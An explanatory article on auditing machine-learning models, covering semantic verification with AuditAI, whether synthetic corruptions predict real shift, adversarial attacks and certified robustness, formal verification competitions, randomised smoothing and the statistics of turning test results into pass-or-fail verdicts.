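Testing a model on many individual incomes or camera angles can miss the one that causes a failure. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents AuditAI, a method developed at the chip company Nvidia that tries to prove that a requirement holds across a whole range of realistic changes. An auditor might specify that a face classifier must be over 95% accurate whenever the face is turned by less than a certain angle. Turning a face slightly changes many pixels, so methods that allow each pixel to change only a little cannot cover this kind of change.

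AuditAI relies on a generative model, which represents each image as a list of numbers called a latent code and can turn codes back into images. In images of faces, one number would ideally control the angle of the face and another the smile. The classifier's encoder turns an image into this same code, and the rest of the classifier works from the code instead of the pixels.

The auditor then lets one number, z, vary within a range and calculates the lowest and highest values that each layer of the classifier could produce. Suppose the score for the right answer is 3 + 2z and the score for the wrong answer is 1 − z. If z can vary from −0.5 to 0.5, the right answer scores at least 2 and the wrong one at most 1.5, so no value in the range can change the decision. If z can vary from −1 to 1, the right answer can score as low as 1 and the wrong one as high as 2, so the proof fails. In a real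 network, the calculated limits are often wider than the values that can occur, so a failed proof doesn't show that the model would make a mistake.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this on four datasets: ImageNet photographs, CheXpert chest X-rays, faces and towers. The face classifier detects glasses and the tower classifier detects vegetation. The table gives the verified error, which is the share of test images for which the method could not prove that the classifier answers correctly. The column headings give the size of the range as a percentage of the paper's reference value.

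| Test | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 20% | 51% | 89% |
| X-rays, pneumonia | 2% | 12% | 43% |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 3% | 14% | 41% |
| X-rays, fracture | 4% | 14% | 42% |
| Faces, change of pose | 1% | 20% | 48% |
| Faces, change of expression | 1% | 13% | 58% |
| Towers, more or less cloud | 2% | 14% | 44% |
| Towers, brightness | 1% | 18% | 49% |

If the required accuracy is 95%, every test except ImageNet passes at the smallest range, and none passes at the next smallest. The ranges are in units of the latent code, so an auditor would still have to work out how many degrees of rotation they represent.

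The researchers also compared AuditAI with a method that proves robustness to pixel changes. At the same verified error, AuditAI covered image changes about 20% larger. The paper's introduction gives this comparison at 88% verified accuracy, but its results section gives it at 88% verified error, a much weaker result. The table supports the results section.

These results come from classifiers that the researchers built around the shared encoder and trained to pass, with separate training for each range. An auditor who receives a finished model from a supplier could not apply this version of AuditAI without the developer's help.

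The guarantee also depends on the generative model. The proof covers latent codes, so it can be mathematically correct and still not give users the promised protection if the model links codes to real images poorly. A model that learned only from X-rays of standing patients may have no code that properly represents someone lying down. If the number in the code that turns a face also darkens the picture, the proof covers a different set of images from the one in the specification. AuditAI lets users check whether a new image's code lies within the verified range, but an encoder might give a strange image a code within that range.

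Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that people recruited online could not tell the generated X-rays from real ones at up to half the reference range, though people without medical training may not notice a clinically impossible image. They also ran an existing pneumonia detector on the generated images. It was right on 85% of them at the smallest range and 75% at the reference range, so some may not have shown the intended condition. Dünkel and colleagues had similar trouble with their generator and built a filter for images that no longer showed the intended object. It caught 88% of them and wrongly discarded 12% of the good images. Without a filter, the classifier's accuracy looked much lower because the generator's mistakes were counted as classifier errors.

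The guarantee may carry over poorly to X-rays from another collection. The researchers had proved that the pneumonia classifier was right on 88% of the CheXpert test images under any change up to half the reference range. On 5,000 images from a different collection, with no added changes, it was right on only 84%. The comparison model scored 80%, but results varied by three to five points, so AuditAI's advantage is uncertain.

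### Whether artificial corruption predicts real shift

In 2020, the evidence suggested that it mostly did not. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They first allowed for the fact that models with better ordinary accuracy usually do better on shifted data too. Their measure, effective robustness, is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with the same acc₁. If models that score 80% on ordinary images typically score 68% on new ones, a model that scores 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of two points.

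The researchers calculated this for artificial corruptions and for ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that some of them had collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The correlation between the two was only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Training on far more data helped a little, at best reducing the accuracy loss on the new photographs from 8.6 points to 7.5. Most techniques that protected models against artificial changes did not help.

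In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable answer for models that label street scenes. They compared scores on artificially corrupted pictures with scores on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The overall correlation was 0.759, and they conclude that artificial corruption is a reliable substitute. But they used raw scores, so part of the correlation may arise because better models tend to score well on both kinds of image. The two studies are compatible, because a corruption test may help a carmaker choose the model that will score best in bad weather but still be a poor guide to whether a technique improves robustness.

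The overall figure also conceals large differences between conditions.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The artificial snow gave the best prediction even though it didn't look like real snow, so auditors can't judge from a corruption's appearance how well it will predict real performance.

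A high correlation means that the models rank in a similar order, but most auditors also need to know how well a single model will perform. *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared real bad conditions with simulated ones, using data from a car driven around Beijing with cameras and laser sensors. A camera-based car detector scored 7.9 out of 100 in real fog, but between 22.7 and 30.6 in three simulations. With a pass mark of 20, it would have passed in every simulation and failed in real fog. Simulated scores can also be too low. A detector that used the laser sensor scored 58.2 in real moderate snow, but only 18.6 to 33.2 in simulated snow. The real and simulated scenes came from different drives, which may account for some of the gap.

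*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) found a similar pattern in four models that look for road debris in drone images. All four scored lower and raised more false alarms on synthetic images than on real ones, but their order did not change. The best model stayed clearly ahead, though three of the six comparisons between pairs of models were too close to settle. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), however, three training methods ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on naturally shifted images, although two of the methods had only one training run each.

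Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) show in *LAION-C* that the web images used to train recent models already include blurred and noisy pictures. A recent model's high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean that it has seen such images before, not that it copes well with the unexpected. They built six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding each photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and these distinguished between the models much more clearly. If an auditor is checking a claim that a weld model tolerates camera blur, it doesn't matter whether the model learned this from blurred training images, but it matters a great deal if the auditor is using blur to stand in for changes that nobody has specified.

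*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) suggests asking whether the gap between simulated and real conditions can be measured, and whether it would change the test's conclusion. Even a small real sample can help answer both questions. A carmaker with 100 photographs of real fog could run several models on them and on simulated fog. If the models rank in the same order on both sets but score three times higher on the simulated one, the carmaker can use the simulation to choose between models, but not to decide whether the chosen model is safe to drive in fog.

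## How small a change can overturn a prediction?

Besides testing a model on cases that might arise, such as fog or unusual applicants, an auditor can start from an ordinary input and look for the smallest change that alters the decision. If adding €50 to the reported income turns a refusal into an approval, applicants can easily exploit the model, whereas a payslip check will probably catch anyone who has to add €20,000.

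### Two bounds on one distance

For a model f and an input x, the auditor wants to know

r(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

where δ is the alteration and ‖δ‖ is its size. Size usually means either the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs or the largest change to any single feature.

Nobody can calculate r(x) directly for most neural networks, but it is easy to calculate for a linear classifier. Suppose a model approves a loan when 3a + 4b − 10 is above zero, where a and b are two features on a common scale. An applicant with a = 4 and b = 2 has a score of 12 + 8 − 10 = 10. For this applicant, r(x) is the straight-line distance to the nearest point with a score of zero, which is 10 / √(3² + 4²) = 2.

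Without this formula, an auditor would have to find upper and lower bounds on the distance. A crude attack might lower b without changing a. Lowering b by 2.6 brings the score to −0.4 and turns the approval into a refusal. A smaller change might also work, so 2.6 is an upper bound on r(x).

A verifier might instead let a and b each move by up to 1.4 and calculate the lowest possible score, which is 10 − 3 × 1.4 − 4 × 1.4 = 0.2. This is above zero, so no change of 1.4 or less can flip the decision. The value 1.4 is therefore a certified radius, a lower bound on r(x).

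| Tolerance in the claim | What the auditor may conclude for this applicant | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The claim is true | The verifier ruled out every change up to 1.4 |
| 2 | Undecided | No proof reaches 2, and no attack has succeeded within 2 |
| 3 | The claim is false | The attack succeeded at 2.6 |

At a tolerance of 2, the auditor needs a better attack or a tighter proof. The true answer here is borderline, because a change of exactly 2 brings the score to zero, which this model treats as a refusal. The report also has to state how it measures the size of a change. Measured by the largest change to any single feature, the same applicant is 10/7, or about 1.43, from the boundary.

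AI Qualify combines attacks with verification, but Deloitte reverses the usual labels for the bounds. Its paper calls the attack result a "lower bound" on the effort an attacker needs and the verified result an "upper bound" on the tolerable deviation. The labels have some logic, since an attacker looks for the least effort and a verifier for the most noise that is safe. But a reader who took them in their usual sense would think that no change smaller than the attack result of 2.6 could flip the decision.

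Deloitte also scores each type of decision separately, and would reject a loan model whose refusals are very easy to overturn. This is sensible because applicants want to overturn refusals, and rarely approvals.

For a whole test set, auditors usually fix a tolerance and report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model gets right under every change within the tolerance, including no change. Some inputs that survive one attack would fail under a better one, so the share that survives is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The share that a verifier can prove safe is a lower bound.

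### How attacks search, and how they miss

The most widely used attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates which small change to the input would most increase the model's error and takes a step in that direction. If the altered input is outside the tolerance, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed point. It repeats these steps, often 100 times or more. On the linear classifier, PGD would lower a and b together in the ratio 3 to 4 and flip the decision at a distance of 2, which the crude attack overstated by 30%.

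PGD can do much worse than this if the gradient is useless. Suppose the developer adds a step that rounds a and b to whole numbers before the model scores them. A tiny change to a or b now usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The rounding has made the model easier to fool, even though it looks immune when tested with PGD. A change of size only about 1.58, which lowers a to just under 3.5 and b to just under 0.5, makes them round to 3 and 0, which score −1.

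*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how to bypass this kind of defence. The attacker runs the model with the rounding in place, but calculates the gradient as if there were no rounding. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still useful. For defences that add random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on missing or misleading gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. One of the other two, a form of adversarial training, kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

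Athalye and colleagues also list signs, easily checked by an auditor, that an attack is failing for the wrong reason. An attack that uses the gradient should do better than one that uses only the model's outputs, and an attack that takes many small steps should do better than one that takes a single large step. Random guessing should not find failures that the gradient attack missed. With no limit on the size of the change, an attack should always succeed, since it could replace the whole image.

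Two years later, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen of these defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, without needing new techniques. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The researchers concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

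*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, an automated test that runs four different attacks and leaves the user no settings to misconfigure. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one needs only the model's outputs. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, a version of AutoAttack that uses slightly more computation found a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one model. For 13 models, the drop was more than ten percentage points.

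One cause was extreme confidence. If a model gives the right answer a probability very close to 100%, the computer can round the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found a model where this happened for almost every pixel. Dividing all its scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of its decisions, and the attack started to work.

AutoAttack and adaptive attacks can be used together. Croce and Hein present their suite as the minimum test for any new defence, so an expert using adaptive attacks may still find weaknesses that it misses.

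### Current practice and scores

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, runs AutoAttack on the models it lists and also accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders. Its goal is to show the best available estimate of each model's robustness.

The choice of attack still matters on recent models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of a group of ImageNet classifiers under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. Every model's accuracy was lower under AutoAttack, by between 2.3 and 6 points. Two models also changed order. The first led by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trailed by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack, although theAutoAttack gap is too small to show which is more robust on 1,000 images.

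*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset. A change of 8/255 means the attacker may alter every pixel value by up to 8 on the usual 0–255 scale.

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
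| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The last column overstates how much accuracy models lose on unaltered images by being robust, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary ones of the same design, the robust models were 8.5 points less accurate on average. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the robustness figures may understate what developers could achieve now. For the listed models, though, the figures can only be too high, since a better attack would lower them.

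### Proof by bound propagation

Formal verification, for which ISO and IEC have published a standard, gives the lower bound on the size of change that can overturn a prediction. The auditor gives the verifier a network, a range of inputs and a property, such as that the answer stays the same. The verifier either proves the property for the whole range, returns an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or runs out of time without deciding.

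Most verifiers use bound propagation, the layer-by-layer calculation behind AuditAI, and have to overcome its loose bounds. Suppose a small network has one input x between −1 and 1, and gives the right answer when this score is positive:

score = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

Each "max" term is a ReLU, a common building block of neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each ReLU can reach 1, so the simplest calculation gives a lowest score of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and the proof fails. But x cannot be both positive and negative, so only one ReLU can be above zero at a time, and the true lowest score is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

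Branch and bound solves this by splitting the problem. When x is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is zero and the score is at least 0.5. When x is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU is zero and the score is also at least 0.5, so the property holds for the whole range. If the proof had failed for one half, the verifier would have split that half again. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce over a billion.

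Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. Between −1 and 1, the first ReLU is at most (x + 1)/2, and the second is at most (1 − x)/2. These two lines add up to 1, so the score is at least 0.5, and the verifier doesn't need to split. In larger networks, bounds from such lines are also somewhat loose, so verifiers combine them with splitting.

### What verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual competition that measures progress in verification. The best tools were again those that combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers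 built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The success rate varies greatly from one kind of network to another.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
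| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is over 1,000 times larger than the transformers tested, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The transformer problems allow every pixel to change by 1/255, and their designers removed the easy ones. Transformers also contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. The transformers tested have two or three layers, while those behind commercial language models have billions of parameters. A supplier's statement that a tool "scales to 138 million parameters" means little unless it also gives the type of network and the size of the change.

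An auditor can be unable to reach a verdict when a verification tool leaves too many cases undecided. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that developers had trained to be easy to verify, with 10,000 test images for each classifier and up to 1,000 seconds per image. For one CIFAR-10 network and changes of up to 8/255, the tool proved 35.5% of the images safe and left 1.3% undecided, so robust accuracy lies between 35.5% and 36.8%. For a wider network and changes of up to 2/255, it proved 60.3% safe and left 14.3% undecided. That network's robust accuracy therefore lies between 60.3% and 74.6%, and an auditor with a pass mark of 70% could not say whether it passes.

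The 35.5% is less than half of the leaderboard's 75.3% for the same dataset and size of change. The gap shows how much performance a developer may currently have to give up to get a proof. The verified network is also right on only 57% of unaltered images, compared with 93.6% for the leaderboard model. Because the two figures come from different models, the gap doesn't measure how much the attacks missed.

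Verifiers also make mistakes. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. The designers had filtered out most images with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed on this set. On another set, the organisers penalised seven of ACT's 72 answers. An auditor should first test a verifier on problems with known answers, and the competition includes some, such as logic puzzles rewritten as networks and networks with hidden counterexamples. The winner received its only penalty on the hidden counterexamples.

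Rounding also adds doubt. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the deployed network rounds at every step, so an input very close to the boundary can get different predictions on different software. The competition fixes one software version to make its rulings repeatable. An auditor should record which software version the model runs on for the same reason.

### Randomised smoothing

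Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier without analysing the original network's internals. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input only slightly changes the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority.

If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has a probability of at least p, which must be above 50%, the certified radius is

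R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The size here is straight-line distance. The formula assumes the worst possible shape for the original model's boundary, which turns out to be a straight line. For a linear classifier, the radius is therefore exact. With σ = 1, the loan applicant at distance 2 gets an approval on 97.7% of noisy copies, and R = 1 × 2 = 2.

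The auditor doesn't know p and has to estimate it. They use a small first sample to find the answer that is probably most common, then count how often that answer occurs in a larger, fresh sample. A standard statistical formula turns the count into a value that p exceeds with, say, 99.9% confidence. If this value is 50% or less, the method gives no certificate.

Suppose 977 of 1,000 noisy copies lead to approval. The auditor can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 95.8%, which gives a radius of 1.73. If the auditor runs the model on 100 times as many copies and 97,725 of the 100,000 lead to approval, the lower limit on p rises to 97.6% and the radius increases by 0.24 to 1.97.

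Unlike a deterministic proof, each certificate has a chance of being wrong, here at most 0.1%. This is separate from the sampling error in a failure rate measured on a test set. The certificate also covers only the majority vote, so a lender that deploys the original model gets no guarantee. If it deploys the vote, it has to run the model many times for each applicant. However, the method needs only the model's outputs and works on networks too large or complicated for bound propagation.

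More noise can increase the certified radius, but it also hides details the model needs to answer correctly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see, and that the method requires substantial computation. It concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scale, proof and practical robustness.

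### Whether such small changes matter in use

Carmakers worry about fog and dirty lenses, and a certificate for tiny pixel changes covers neither. Even when verification problems use realistic kinds of change, the changes can be very small. In one set from the competition, a camera in a room moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties, but a camera on a working robot will move much further.

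RobustBench answers this objection by listing research in which robustness to small changes was useful, including work on security, interpretability and unfamiliar perturbations. Security is a good reason to want this robustness, because an attacker will use any change that works, however unnatural. Natural change is a weaker reason, because most protection against small changes did not help on Taori and colleagues' new photographs.

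Verification can cover more than changes to pixels. The inputs to the aircraft networks describe the state of the aircraft, so a proof covers a range of flight situations. When researchers first checked these properties, some runs took days and some never finished. The winner has now settled all 186 with a limit of about two minutes each. For images, another set of problems uses a generative model to slant handwritten digits. Six tools settled all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to 8. As with AuditAI, these results depend on how realistic the generator is.

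Text is harder to audit. One set of problems takes a sentence, such as a question to a medical chatbot, and generates rewordings with the same meaning. It converts each one into a list of 30 numbers and draws the smallest box that contains them all. A classifier should give every point in the box the same label. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. Some of those counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in a box need not correspond to any sentence a person could type.

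The objection is weak against the lender's claim, because 5% errors in reported income occur in practice and a proof for that range covers the cases the lender is concerned about. For the weld inspection model, a pixel certificate could prove that small manipulations of the image file won't change the prediction, but the factory would still need to test the model on photographs from its own cameras.

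## How do test results become a verdict?

Most audit evidence comes from a limited number of tests, not from a proof that covers every input in its range. The auditor has to determine which failure rates the results rule out, then compare those rates with a limit that somebody has chosen. Either step can go wrong even when every measurement is correct.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the weld inspection model makes no mistakes on n photographs. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because rare failures may not have come up. If the model fails each independent test with probability p, it gets through all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor finds the p at which this probability is down to 5%:

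(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean result.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 200 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses the first two sizes, rounded up, to test software that estimates customers' ages at self-service tills. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the figure 2,995 for software that reads financial documents.

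A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 tests. A model that fails exactly 1 time in 10,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. If the auditor is willing to extend the run to 47,000 tests after one failure, the model's overall chance of passing rises to about 8%. The auditor should therefore fix the number of tests and the number of failures allowed before starting.

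Zero-failure tests are also hard on good models. A model that fails 1 time in 20,000 is twice as good as a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 tests cleanly. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for a test that is fair to both sides:

n ≥ ( z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)) )² / (p₀ − p)²,

where p₀ is the limit and p is the rate the developer expects. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted chances of failing a good model and passing a bad one, and both are 1.645 if each chance is 5%. For this example the formula gives about 315,000 tests, with roughly 22 failures allowed. A developer who can't afford that many has to build a much better model than the limit requires, or accept that a good model will often fail.

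All these figures assume independent tests. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns laser sensors on cars, counts either frames or whole recorded sequences, depending on which the test can treat as independent draws. If a car records 30,000 frames on 100 drives and the frames from each drive are nearly identical, the evidence is closer to 100 tests than to 30,000.

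The paper also requires enough units for each condition. Suppose age-estimation software makes no mistakes on 600 young people, 100 of each age from 12 to 17. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.5% on average across all the ages, but 3% for 17-year-olds, who are the easiest to mistake for adults.

### Drawing tests as inputs occur

A large test can still give the wrong result if its mix of inputs differs from the mix in actual use. Wiesbrock imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, sold with a promise of 90% accuracy in Germany. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. The system passes the first test and fails the second, though both testers counted correctly. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the true accuracy there is 90.7%.

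Either tester could have reached 90.7% by weighting the results for each animal by how common it is. But reweighting can make the result less certain, a drawback Wiesbrock notes in general terms. The tester with only 100 dogs has a rough estimate for dogs, and that estimate now counts for three-sevenths of the result. The reweighted figure is about as uncertain as one from a representative sample a third of the size. If the test set had no dogs, reweighting could not correct for their absence.

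An auditor may have good reason to test rare conditions more often than they occur in practice. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, allow this if the auditor adjusts the calculation to account for it. They also ask for a written description of the application that is precise enough for someone outside the project to draw a random example from it. For a medical scanner, the description includes the machine's specification and how staff position the patient. Without such a description, nobody can say what the test data should represent.

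### The audit as a hypothesis test

A statistical test starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur compare this to a legal presumption, which determines who has to prove the case. An auditor who presumes that a model complies has to prove that it doesn't, but if the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, the developer has to supply enough evidence that it does.

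The choice of presumption matters most when the result is close to the required threshold. Suppose the lender's model must be at least 88% accurate. The auditor tests it on 1,000 applications and accepts a 5% chance of rejecting the presumption when it is true.

| Correct decisions | Verdict if compliance is presumed | Verdict if non-compliance is presumed |
|---|---|---|
| 850 | Fail | Fail |
| 870 | Pass | Fail |
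| 890 | Pass | Fail |
| 910 | Pass | Pass |

The model made 890 correct decisions, a score of 89%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 87.2%. That lower limit comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact calculation that *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses to judge whether a revised AI agent is better than the old one.

Presuming compliance also rewards a developer who limits the auditor's access. With only 50 applications, the auditor could reject the model only if it got 39 or fewer right. A model with a true accuracy of 80%, far below the limit, would pass more than half the time. For a claim about safety, it is usually better to presume non-compliance, so that a lack of evidence counts against the claim.

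The two possible mistakes are rarely equally harmful. A lender that wrongly passes a model makes bad loans, while one that wrongly fails a model loses time. If bad loans are worse, the lender should presume that the model is non-compliant. It might also lower what Cen and Alur describe as the audit's tolerance, the accepted chance of wrongly abandoning that presumption, from 5% to 1%.

The number of tests also matters. Suppose an audit presumes compliance and runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A model that meets all 20 requirements has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. If the audit presumes non-compliance and the model must pass all 20, a model that falls short on one requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing, because it would have to pass that test by chance. But this protection disappears if the developer may choose which of the 20 results to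 report.

An auditor may also want to state several bounds and be 95% confident that all of them hold. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% chance of error among the bounds. With five bounds, each gets 1%, and the number of clean tests needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 rises from 2,995 to 4,603. Cen and Alur note that reusing the same data across audits undermines the basic guarantees, and that this becomes a serious problem when developers can learn from each result.

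### A proposed statistical certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes using this kind of reasoning to certify high-risk AI systems. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate. The developer then uses the statistical tools RoMA and gRoMA to estimate an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes if the bound is within the limit. The tools need the model's confidence scores but not its parameters.

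*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) measures a model's robustness around a single input. In one example, Levy and Katz made 10,000 randomly disturbed copies of a photograph and recorded the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. They counted a copy as a failure if this confidence exceeded 60%. Failures can be so rare that counting them takes too many copies, so RoMA fits a bell curve to the confidence scores and calculates how much of it lies above the threshold. Here the scores averaged 49.9% with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points, which put the threshold about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. The robustness score is the share of the curve below the threshold, about 96%.

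The calculation requires the scores to follow a bell curve, which they did for only 1,282 of the 10,000 images in the test set. For the rest, RoMA applies a mathematical transformation and tests again for a bell curve. If the scores still fail, it gives no result. Randomised smoothing doesn't require a bell curve because it counts the model's answers.

gRoMA extends the method to a whole category, such as all pictures of ships, by averaging the scores of a sample of images. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, used 100 images for each of ten categories. The averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, but with an error margin of five percentage points. The result for cats therefore supports a claim of about 94.5%, not 99.5%.

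Even that margin is doubtful. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires firm limits on how far each score can vary. The researchers assumed that every score falls within five standard deviations of the mean. The only certain limits are 0 and 1, and with those the inequality allows up to a 61% chance that the average overstates robustness by five points or more. gRoMA also leaves out images that the model gets wrong before any disturbance. The model in the experiment was wrong on 6.3% of ordinary test images, so its failure rate in use would be much higher than the scores suggest.

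The best evidence for RoMA comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compared it with an exact method on six small networks. RoMA's estimates were always within one percentage point of the exact results. However, those networks failed on between 10.6% and 95% of disturbed inputs. Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic braking system with a permitted failure rate of one in a billion, which is ten million times smaller than one percentage point.

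A rate of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the average, and a sample of 10,000 copies has no data that far out to check the curve against. If a pocket of failures took up a millionth of the permitted range, 10,000 copies would miss it 99% of the time, and the scores could still look like a bell curve. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing a narrow pocket would inflate the score and could lead to an unsafe system being certified.

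The braking example is a proof of concept without measured results. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality but don't give the number. For 99% confidence, with scores that can range from 0 to 1, the sample size is about 2.3 billion billion images. Counting passed tests instead would take 4.6 billion, with no failures. The limit in the example is per hour of driving, whereas gRoMA estimates a rate per image. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so the developer would have to work out how failures on single images add up to a failure to brake.

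If the scores don't follow a bell curve, Levy and Perl suggest checking every possible input, where that is feasible, or narrowing the range of disturbances. *Towards Robust LLMs* gives an example of narrowing, using models that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. The scores did not follow a bell curve when the researchers introduced typing errors, but for most sentences they did when the researchers replaced words with similar ones. Levy and Perl treat word replacement as a way to recover the guarantee, but the resulting certificate doesn't cover typing errors. RoMA's estimate for typing errors was accurate, at 94.44% against an exact 94.61%, although the method could not guarantee it.

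Separating the process into two stages is useful even without these tools. An authority could set the limit in public and leave auditors to count failures, at least where the limit is closer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in a billion.

### Where thresholds come from

Nessler and colleagues want minimum requirements to be based on an analysis of the harm that failures would cause. Suppose a factory makes a million welds a year, 10,000 of them are bad, and it can tolerate ten bad welds reaching customers. The inspection model may then miss at most 1 bad weld in 1,000, and to support that, the auditor needs to test it on 2,995 bad welds without a miss. These numbers are easy to calculate once someone has decided that ten bad welds are tolerable. Levy and Perl compare that decision to setting a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some accidents in return for faster travel.

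The EU AI Act asks for "appropriate" robustness without giving a number. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, offer developers a rule for choosing one:

threshold = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated loss).

The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or technical standard. The claimed level is the robustness the developer states in the system's documentation. If the floor is 0.85, the claimed level is 0.93 and the tolerated loss is 0.05, the threshold is 0.88, because the claimed level minus the tolerated loss is higher than the floor. A system that withstands 90% of the test attacks passes, and one that withstands 87% fails even though it is above the floor.

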